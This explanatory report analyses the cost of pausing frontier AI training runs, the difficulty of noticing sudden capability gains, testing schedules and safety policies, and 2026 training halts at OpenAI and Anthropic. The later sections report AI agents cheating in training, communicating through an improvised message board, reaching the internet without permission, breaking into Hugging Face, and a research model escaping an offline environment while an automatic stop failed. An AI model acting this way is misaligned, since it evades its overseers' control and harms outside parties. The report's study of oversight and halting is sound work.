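Developers rarely publish the cost of a single run, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of arithmetic. Denain and Wu work out how many GPU-hours a run needs (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour) and multiply by the hourly price:

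cost = operations / (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for RL. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and a standard chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. On these assumptions, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, like the earlier pretraining example, takes between 96 million and 225 million GPU-hours and costs between $144 million and $674 million.

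Estimates for real models fall in a similar range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts figures from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These figures cover each run's energy and its share of the hardware's working life. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, but they probably overstate the cost because developers usually own their hardware or rent it at private rates.

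In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. It also estimated that hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy only 2% to 6%.

Company accounts show much larger sums because they also cover experiments and serving customers. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D share goes to final runs, as in the estimates for earlier years, those runs will cost about $2.5 billion. That sum covers several models,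 so $1 billion is a reasonable round figure for one very large run.

### Which costs count

When people talk about the cost of a halt, they can mean any of five things:

| Cost | What it covers | Does it count against a pause? | Does it count against abandonment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | Money and compute already spent | No | No |
| Cost to finish | What the rest of the run will take | No, the developer pays it later | No, the developer saves it |
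| Idle cost | Hardware that does no useful work during the halt | Yes | Yes, until other work fills the machines |
| Delay cost | What the developer loses because the model arrives later | Yes | Yes, and without a replacement it loses the model's whole value |
| Restart cost | Investigation, repairs and tests before training continues | Yes | Only if a new run follows |

Stopping a run often saves less cash than the table suggests. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending regardless of how heavily customers use its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, or about $194 million a day. Most of that is for computing, and Anthropic can't get that money back by stopping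 a run.

A company that owns its machines is in much the same position. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Shutting the whole site for two weeks would save at most about $35 million in operating costs, and the owner would still have paid the $38 billion.

For both companies, the real loss from an idle GPU-hour is the work the chip could have done. The rental price is a convenient measure of that work's value because it is what others will pay for the hour, but it can be too low when capacity is scarce. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which TMTPost says cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. If a developer is buying extra capacity at those prices while its own machines stand idle, each idle hour costs it the higher price. A developer that rents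 by the hour can hand the machines back, but may have to pay more to get them again.

### What a two-week pause costs

The cost of a pause is the sum of the idle, delay and restart costs. The idle cost is

idle cost = machines × hourly price × hours × (1 − reuse share)

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each costs $7.2 million a day, or about $101 million for 14 days. If other useful work offsets 70% of that, the idle cost is about $30 million. If it offsets 50%, the idle cost is about $50 million.

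These sums are small for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia GPU, so 100,000 of them would be about 6% of the total. Leaving 100,000 GPUs completely idle for two weeks would waste less than the $108 million Anthropic spent on compute in an average day in the third quarter.

A halt to all frontier training would cost much more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, two weeks of compute cost about $1.5 billion. If the halt freed 40% of that compute and permitted work could fill only a quarter of the freed machines, as in the earlier invented example, the idle cost would be about $450 million.

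Delay can easily cost more than idle machines. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). If a new model raised that revenue by 10%, and half of the increase paid for the compute to serve customers, the model would bring in about $4 billion a year after that expense, or $11 million a day. A two-week delay would then cost about $155 million.

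That is probably too high for many pauses. It assumes that the model's useful life ends on a fixed date, for instance because a better model replaces it, so a two-week delay in release permanently shortens that life by two weeks. If the end date moves back too, the developer earns most of the same money two weeks later. The end of training also doesn't always determine the release date, since staff can prepare the product and test the latest checkpoint during the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon after the August pause and said the pause would affect later ones.

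On the other hand, a paused run falls behind as chips and training methods improve. Epoch AI uses this effect to estimate the longest sensible run, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with better hardware and methods. Suppose progress halves the compute needed for a given result every year. A run that started two weeks later would need 2.6% less compute, but one that started six months later would need 29% less. After a pause that long, the developer might prefer a fresh run. Delay can also mean losing ground to rivals, which is harder to price.

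The restart itself costs only $50,000, assuming it takes ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. Finding and fixing the problem costs more. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That estimate leaves out staff time and securing the training systems, which OpenAI said had come at "great cost" without giving a figure.

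The example pause costs $200 million, made up of $30 million for idle machines, $155 million for delay and $15 million for the investigation. If it could prevent $10 billion of damage, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 2%. Much less evidence would justify stopping for a day, which would cost about $18 million in idle time and delay even if no other job used the machines. If a day's investigation were enough to avert the same damage, a chance of danger of about 0.2% would justify it.

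So the second premise looks sound for a short pause of one run at a large developer, since $200 million is about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. Interrupting a run costs a small developer less, but the investigation may be harder to afford. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over the year that Denain and Wu examined, so a $15 million investigation would equal more than a tenth of that.

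The premise is weaker for a halt lasting many months. The $70.7 billion Anthropic owes over a year equals 87% of its run-rate revenue in October, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Compute rose from 48% of revenue that quarter to 58% in the third. Anthropic could absorb a long halt more easily if customers were happy with its existing models, but if many of them left, it would still owe the money for its machines.

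### The pull of money already spent

Suppose a developer has spent $800 million on a $1 billion run and then finds that the model is too dangerous to release to more than a few vetted customers. Finishing would cost another $200 million, but the developer now expects the finished model to be worth only $150 million, so it would lose another $50 million by continuing. It should stop, however much it has already spent. Continuing because stopping would "waste" the earlier money is the sunk-cost fallacy, since that money is gone either way.

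Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested how common this mistake is in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked one group to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another company began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. A second group was told about the same rival plane but asked whether to spend $1 million on starting such a project, and 10 of 60 said yes.

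Some of the difference between the two groups could be sensible. People in the second group may have doubted that $1 million could build a plane at all, whereas $1 million looks like enough to finish a project that is 90% complete.

Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoids this problem. Sixty people who came to buy season tickets were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8 for the same tickets. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price attended 4.1 on average, compared with 3.3 in each discounted group. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half of the season.

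The researchers also found that people who had already invested in a project rated its chance of success higher than people who judged the same project without having invested. Having taken economics courses didn't reduce the effect. Executives who know about the fallacy may still commit it when deciding whether to halt a training run, and they may do so by overestimating the run's chance of success rather than by openly arguing that they have spent too much to stop.

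Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) found that personal responsibility makes the problem worse. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Some chose which division got the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them that the division had done well or badly and gave them another $20 million to allocate. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave less than $10 million.

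The students had no real money at stake, but *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) later found a similar pattern in 132 California banks over nine years. Banks were more willing to recognize and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers differ from old ones in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. Still, it suggests that a developer should give the power to halt a run to somebody who didn't approve it.

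In these studies, the radar plane had become a poor investment, and Staw's students kept funding a division that was doing badly. A model that has unexpectedly become very good at finding flaws in software may instead be worth more than its makers had hoped, so they could want to finish it even if they ignored the money already spent.

### Why a late halt is harder anyway

Suppose a $1 billion run will yield a model worth $3 billion, and an unfinished model is worth nothing. Once a fraction f of the run is complete, finishing is worth

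$3 billion − (1 − f) × $1 billion

more than abandoning it, leaving aside any harm the model might do. At 10% complete, the developer still has to spend $900 million, so finishing is worth $2.1 billion more. At 80% complete, only $200 million remains to be spent and the difference is $2.8 billion. Sunk cost doesn't appear in this sum. The difference grows because less remains to be paid for the same model.

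The expected harm needed to justify abandoning a run therefore grows as the run proceeds. The table compares abandoning the run with the two-week pause above, assuming that either would prevent $10 billion of damage if the danger is real.

| Run complete | Cost to finish | Loss from abandoning | Chance of danger that justifies abandoning | Chance of danger that justifies pausing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
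| 10% | $900 million | $2.1 billion | 21% | 2% |
| 50% | $500 million | $2.5 billion | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | $200 million | $2.8 billion | 28% | 2% |

The more valuable the model, the less it matters how late the run is halted. If the model were worth $30 billion, abandoning the run would lose $29.1 billion at 10% of the way through and only slightly more, $29.8 billion, at 80%. For a model worth $1.1 billion, the loss would rise from $200 million to $900 million. A developer that expects enormous profits will find it hard to give up a run at any stage.

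These sums also assume that nothing replaces the abandoned model. If the developer could spend another $1 billion on a safer run and get an equally valuable model, that alternative would be worth $2 billion, before counting the cost of any delay. Abandoning the first run would then lose the developer only $100 million at 10% complete and $800 million at 80%. These are the amounts already spent, because the developer would have to pay for the same progress again. An executive who objects that a halt would "cost us $800 million" may therefore be right if the company intends to repeat the run.

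A developer that pauses a run keeps the checkpoint and can later finish the model for the same remaining cost, so it loses only the idle, delay and restart costs. These depend on the length of the pause and the size of the cluster, and they are about the same whether the run is 10% or 80% complete. Delay may cost somewhat more near the end if the developer has already promised customers a release date.

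A nearly complete run can justify a longer pause than one at an earlier stage. At about $13 million a day for idle machines and delay, the cost of a pause would equal the value of finishing the run after about five months if the run were 10% complete, and about seven months if it were 80% complete. In practice, the developer would probably move the machines to another large project well before then. An indefinite pause can therefore become abandonment, and executives who expect that may resist a pause as strongly as they would resist abandoning the run.

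### The cost of resuming under safer conditions

After a pause, the rest of the run may cost more than before. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring closer monitoring of all RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use much more compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads.

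The added cost for a run is therefore

20% × share of compute that goes to monitored inference × cost to finish

Monitoring costs close to nothing in pretraining, because the model isn't acting, but it can cost a substantial amount in RL. If generating attempts takes 50% to 80% of the compute, in line with Chen and colleagues' timings, and $500 million of an RL run remains, monitoring would add $50 million to $80 million. Even the lower figure is more than the $30 million of idle cost in the two-week example. If the developer can't get extra machines, the run takes longer instead, and 50 remaining days become 55 to 58.

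Monitoring also continues after the run ends. A company that spent $2.5 billion a year on final runs, half of it on monitored inference, would pay $250 million a year for monitoring, not counting experiments. OpenAI's bill is unknown because the company hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web.

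If the developer would have needed the monitoring within a few months anyway, the halt has only brought this expense forward. But managers who know that training will resume only under stricter rules may see a request for a two-week pause as a request to accept higher costs for years. They should also count what the monitoring saves. If a model learns to cheat on its tests during training, the compute used from then on is wasted. Catching the cheating on the second day instead of the tenth saves eight days of training, worth $58 million on the example cluster.

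## Noticing a sudden capability gain while the run is still going

A large developer can afford a short pause, but it will order one only if somebody notices the capability gain in time. The third premise, that somebody will notice in time, is harder to support than the first two. Engineers monitor a run mainly to check whether training is working, and the measurements they use for this can miss a dangerous new skill.

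### What developers see during a run

In pretraining, engineers watch the loss, which is an average over every token in a batch, so a change in one skill barely moves it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill. When the model suddenly learns that skill, the probability it gives to the right token in those cases rises from under 1% to about 60%. The loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5, but the average loss falls by only 4.5/10,000, or 0.00045. Nobody would spot that on a graph, because the loss normally varies by more than that from one batch to the next.

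Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that breakthroughs happen often during training and that averaging the loss conceals them. Their method splits changes in the loss into components and groups examples whose loss changes similarly. On arithmetic and English text, they found groups that matched recognizable breakthroughs in the model's abilities. A developer could use a method like this to find breakthroughs that nobody had thought to test for, though someone would still have to work out which ones were dangerous.

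In the RL stage, engineers also see the average reward. It is more informative than the loss because it measures success at whole tasks, but it covers only the training tasks, and it also rises when the model learns to cheat. Engineers can also read the model's attempts, including the reasoning it writes before it acts. There are far too many for people to read them all, so developers use other models to search them for signs of trouble.

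The most direct way to measure a dangerous ability during training is to test a checkpoint on tasks that require it. Developers recognize some gains before release, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it judged that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. But a test covers only the abilities that engineers thought to include, and measures them only as they were at that checkpoint.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

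Occasional tests would be enough if abilities always grew gradually. Researchers have argued about whether they do since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't (as given in *Emergence*, 2025). On tasks that test such abilities, models below a certain size scored no better than chance, while larger ones scored far above it.

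Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in capability came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a question has a ten-token answer and earns credit only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per token it succeeds in 35%, and at 95% in 60%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden jump in the final score, and the jump mostly disappears if the test gives partial credit.

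Both papers mainly compared finished models of different sizes, but a developer deciding whether to halt needs to know what happens within one run. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) looked at checkpoints saved during training. On tasks where final scores seemed to jump with model size, scores improved fairly smoothly during training, although they fluctuated a lot. But *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) suggests that a smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt changes.

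The clearest recent evidence for abrupt gains within a run comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study covered models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs at each size, each starting from different random weights. In one task, the model saw a sequence ending in nine, then the same sequence without its last number, and had to supply the nine. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The same fraction of a ten-week run is about half a day.

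The jump came at different points in different runs, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The researchers then copied attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token affects a prediction, from the first checkpoint with the skill into the one before it. With these patterns, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could. So a model that completely fails a test may need only a small change to pass it.

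These models are tiny by frontier standards, and the skills were simple. Breaking into a company's network requires many skills, and if each arrives at a different time, the overall ability may improve gradually. But an intrusion also resembles the ten-token answer, because one failed step can ruin the whole attempt. If a model's success rate on each of ten necessary steps rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the intrusion rises from 11% to 60%. Sudden gains can therefore be harmful even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, but their argument suggests scoring each step separately. A developer that does this can see the improvement well before the model completes a whole intrusion.

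### Predicting a gain before it arrives

Developers routinely train small models to predict how a large one will perform. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes this as a standard way to choose training data and settings, but warns that it isn't always reliable. On some tests, only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance. If every small model scores at chance, their scores give little idea of when a larger one will begin to succeed.

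Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict capability gains from measurements taken during the run. Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language with the same settings but different random seeds. Before the models learned to continue a passage they had seen earlier, they developed an internal mechanism for keeping track of the previous token. The appearance of this mechanism predicted when the copying ability would arrive, with a typical warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. The best rule based on the loss gave a warning of only 50 steps.

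Fifteen percent of a ten-week run is more than ten days, enough time to prepare a thorough test. But the method works only if researchers already know which mechanism comes before the ability. They know this for copying repeated text because it is one of the most closely studied skills in small models. Finding similar early signs for hacking would be much harder, and Howe limits the result to small models and abilities with known precursors.

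### Why an unfinished model looks weaker than it is

A model partway through pretraining has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. If engineers ask it to find a flaw in a program, it may continue with a second question or an imaginary forum discussion. A low score on such a test could mean that the model can't find the flaw or that it generated something other than an answer.

Engineers can test a mid-run checkpoint by putting several solved examples before the question, so that a correct answer is the natural continuation. This works well for short questions but is awkward for tasks that take hundreds of actions with tools. They can instead briefly train a copy of the model to follow instructions and use tools, and then test the copy. This gives a better estimate, but a few days of extra training can't match everything the finished model will receive. The checkpoint may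 also score lower because it hasn't had the small updates made at the end of a run.

Elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, is difficult even with finished models. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about changes to Anthropic's safety policy, an employee wrote that the company's tests had involved "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough below the dangerous levels for this not to matter. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it gets weaker as models approach those levels.

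The problem is smaller in the RL stage, when the model already follows instructions and uses tools. The main difficulty then is time, because a long task can take a model many hours, and engineers then have to check whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the task was broken. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that before July 2026, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in one hacking test. Some of those tasks may not have a known solution.

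New tests are also slow to make. Timing skilled people on 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task, would require a developer to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work. By January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). A developer can run a set of automatic tests overnight, but a thorough assessment of one dangerous ability is more likely to take days or weeks.

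### How often developers test

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from other sources.

Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a company uses three times as much compute and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Within a single run the methods mostly stay the same, so effective compute rises in proportion to the training done. The rule of testing at each fourfold increase therefore requires fewer tests than it may seem to. If engineers tested a model a quarter of the way through a ten-week run, the next test would be due only at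 the end, seven and a half weeks later.

The first policy also included a sixfold buffer, to leave room for growth before a model reached a dangerous level. With tests at every fourfold increase, that left a factor of 1.5 to spare. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine its size. At the same time, Anthropic replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements from later training. It said the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. The fourfold rule remained, but *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new wording because the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

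The reason for the change is plausible, since a hurried test that misses an ability can be worse than a later one that finds it. But the change also means the model goes longer without careful testing.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July requires Anthropic to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months, but sets no interval for tests during a training run. If Anthropic determines that a model its staff already use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. This deadline doesn't apply to an unfinished model that nobody uses. Anthropic may well test its models more often than the policy requires, but outsiders can't rely on a particular interval.

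### How much ability can grow between tests

A developer needs to stop before the model reaches a capability threshold, the level of danger at which it has promised to add safeguards or stop. The test must therefore raise an alarm early enough to allow for growth before the next test and while managers decide what to do. If ability doubles at a steady rate,

growth factor = 2^(days between tests + days to decide) / doubling time in days

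where the whole fraction is the power of 2.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly models' time horizons are growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR's November figures put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. If tests are 30 days apart and the developer takes 14 days to decide, a model that passes one test could have a time horizon 32% longer (2^(44/110) = 1.32) by the time the developer acts on the next.

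| Days between tests | Days to decide | Growth factor if ability doubles every 110 days | Growth factor if ability doubles every 55 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 14 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 90 | 14 | 1.93 | 3.7 |
| 180 | 30 | 3.8 | 14 |

If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer that tested monthly would need to set its alarm at about 30 hours (40/1.32) to allow for 32% growth between tests. If each test took a week to run, the growth to allow for would rise to 38% and the alarm would drop to 29 hours.

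The doubling time describes past models fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. A change of that size would put the 32% figure between about 29% and 36%. But the trend has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. A developer that used the older figure would allow for growth of only 16% over the same 44 days. A separate METR assessment, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

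Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In METR's January 2026 results, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. To allow for an error of that size as well as 32% growth, a developer would have to set the alarm for a 40-hour threshold at about 13 hours, which models on the trend would reach about six months before they reached 40 hours. A developer would hardly stop training for six months on that basis, so an alarm this early can only justify closer testing.

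The same percentage increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a model's ability to help make a biological weapon could grow at a different rate.

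The trend's biggest limitation is that it is based on released models, while the developer needs to know about growth inside one run. Even two successive releases can differ by more than the trend implies. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. The trend would have predicted about eight. The range for the newer model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true jump may have been much smaller or larger.

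Within a run, growth could be faster still, because a new model starts with no abilities and has to overtake its predecessor in weeks. If a model's time horizon quadrupled during the last five weeks of a run, it would be doubling every 17.5 days. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold in 44 days, and the run would end before the developer decided whether to halt it. Monthly tests could give enough warning of a gain that follows METR's trend, but a developer worried about a jump within a run would need to test every few days and decide just as quickly.

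### False alarms and missed gains

Testing more often produces more false alarms. If a daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-week run has about an even chance of at least one. Stopping for a day costs about $18 million in the earlier example, so one false alarm is affordable. A daily test with a 10% chance would produce about seven false alarms during the run, and managers would soon want a less sensitive test.

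Even an unreliable alarm can justify a pause. Suppose the model has made a dangerous gain in 10 of every 1,000 tests. If the test catches 90% of those gains and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 cases, it will raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of alarms will be correct. In the earlier cost example, a two-week pause was worthwhile at a 2% chance of a dangerous gain, but abandoning the run required more than 20%. A developer with this test should therefore pause after an alarm, run a more thorough test during the pause, and only then consider abandoning the run.

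Missed gains are harder to count, because a developer may learn of them only after something has gone wrong. Making a test less sensitive reduces false alarms but can make it unreliable when training methods change. In a separate set of small models, Howe compared several warning signs after changing how the models trained. The sign that had best avoided false alarms before the change gave almost no warning after it. A simpler sign still worked but was more likely to raise false alarms. Frontier developers change their training methods with almost every model, so they can't assume that a test tuned on the last run will work as well on the next.

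### Early signs before the Hugging Face incident

In the weeks before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, people noticed a problem, but the work continued. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired the affected system after an outage, but the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19.

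About seven weeks had passed since the first observation. If the margin calculation allows seven weeks for a decision instead of 14 days, growth rises from 32% to about 65%.

The agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, not during a training run, and the early signs were in their behaviour rather than a sudden rise in a test score. But when OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. Engineers could have seen this during the run if they had been looking for those patterns with good enough tools.

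OpenAI was using other models to monitor the reasoning in many of its frontier RL runs, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would work in the next incident, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from this one.

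OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule should make a response much faster in the RL stage, where a model's actions can set off an alert. Pretraining produces no such alerts, so a developer still depends on someone testing a checkpoint for the right ability at the right time.

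## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The fourth premise is that the people in charge will order a halt once they know about the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both ordered halts in 2026, mostly in the RL stage, where models use tools.

| Developer and date | What prompted the halt | What stopped | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | Signs that a model was cheating in training | One RL run, which went back to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost |
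| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks | Changes to RL tasks | About a month |
| Anthropic, summer | Models got into real computer systems during tests | RL training on higher-risk tasks, and some hacking tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the unreleased model Astra was a very capable hacker | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
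| OpenAI, announced August 18 | The same | The start of its largest planned RL run | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and testing of the most capable models, and use of them with tools | September 20 to October 1 |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down in August. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and on August 7 it had found that Astra might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made better safeguards more urgent.

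The company stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it postponed its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly so that staff could study how the models behaved before starting the large run. Product work also continued, as Forlini reported.

The public learned about most of this late. OpenAI's August 18 announcement describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause was probably over by then. But OpenAI had said earlier in the month that it was pausing some work because of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

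In October, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) doesn't report whether this included the large run on hold since August. OpenAI may have started that run, changed it or dropped it.

OpenAI gave no figure for what the pause cost, though it said the new security work had also delayed frontier research.

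OpenAI's leaders explained the slowdown in different ways. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models become more capable, the company wants to be "extremely confident" that it understands what they can do. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The blog thezvi, which quoted Altman's remarks, took misalignment to be the main reason for the slowdown. It also inferred that either the problem went beyond the models that had used the agents' improvised message board, or OpenAI hadn't returned its other models to earlier versions.

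All these explanations could be true, but they imply different conditions for resuming. If the problem was weak security around the training machines, OpenAI could fix that and continue with the same model. If the problem was the model's hacking ability, the company would need safeguards strong enough for an ability that would still be growing. If the model was misaligned, better security alone wouldn't correct it, and it might need further training or a return to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's conditions for the large run were to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment first, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

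### The finding that Astra might be a critical hacking risk

Astra is the only one of these cases in which a developer slowed its work because of a measured ability rather than something a model had done, so it is the closest to the situation described in the reassuring answer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold can't be released until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical threshold in hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

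On August 7, OpenAI said its early tests couldn't rule out this level of ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Starting that day, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including outside training and testing.

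The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk at the Critical threshold, so a developer that already has them could continue without pausing. Forlini describes it as a commitment to pause development at that threshold, which is stricter than its wording. Astra's development slowed because OpenAI lacked these safeguards for many of its training and testing jobs. The jobs that already met the new standard continued.

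OpenAI acted on an early warning and tested Astra more thoroughly afterwards. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra met the threshold, 25 days after saying that it might. If the company had waited for confirmation before acting, Astra's abilities could have kept growing for those 25 days. At the rate of METR's trend, a model's time horizon would grow by about 17% in 25 days (2^(25/110)).

The slowdown ended with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which by December 2026 was one of the strongest models available to the public. OpenAI had therefore used the extra time to prepare safeguards for the model's strong hacking ability rather than to remove it.

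Astra is weaker evidence that a developer would catch a sudden gain partway through a run. OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement how far Astra's training had progressed when the test results caused concern, or how quickly its hacking ability had grown. A model that improved steadily and crossed the threshold near the end of training would have led to the same announcement. OpenAI also had a strong reason to test hacking ability carefully that summer, because its agents had just broken into another company. A gain in an ability that nobody was worried about would be harder to catch.

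### OpenAI's September pause

The next halt followed an incident on September 20, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop then failed. The run continued for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot and *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

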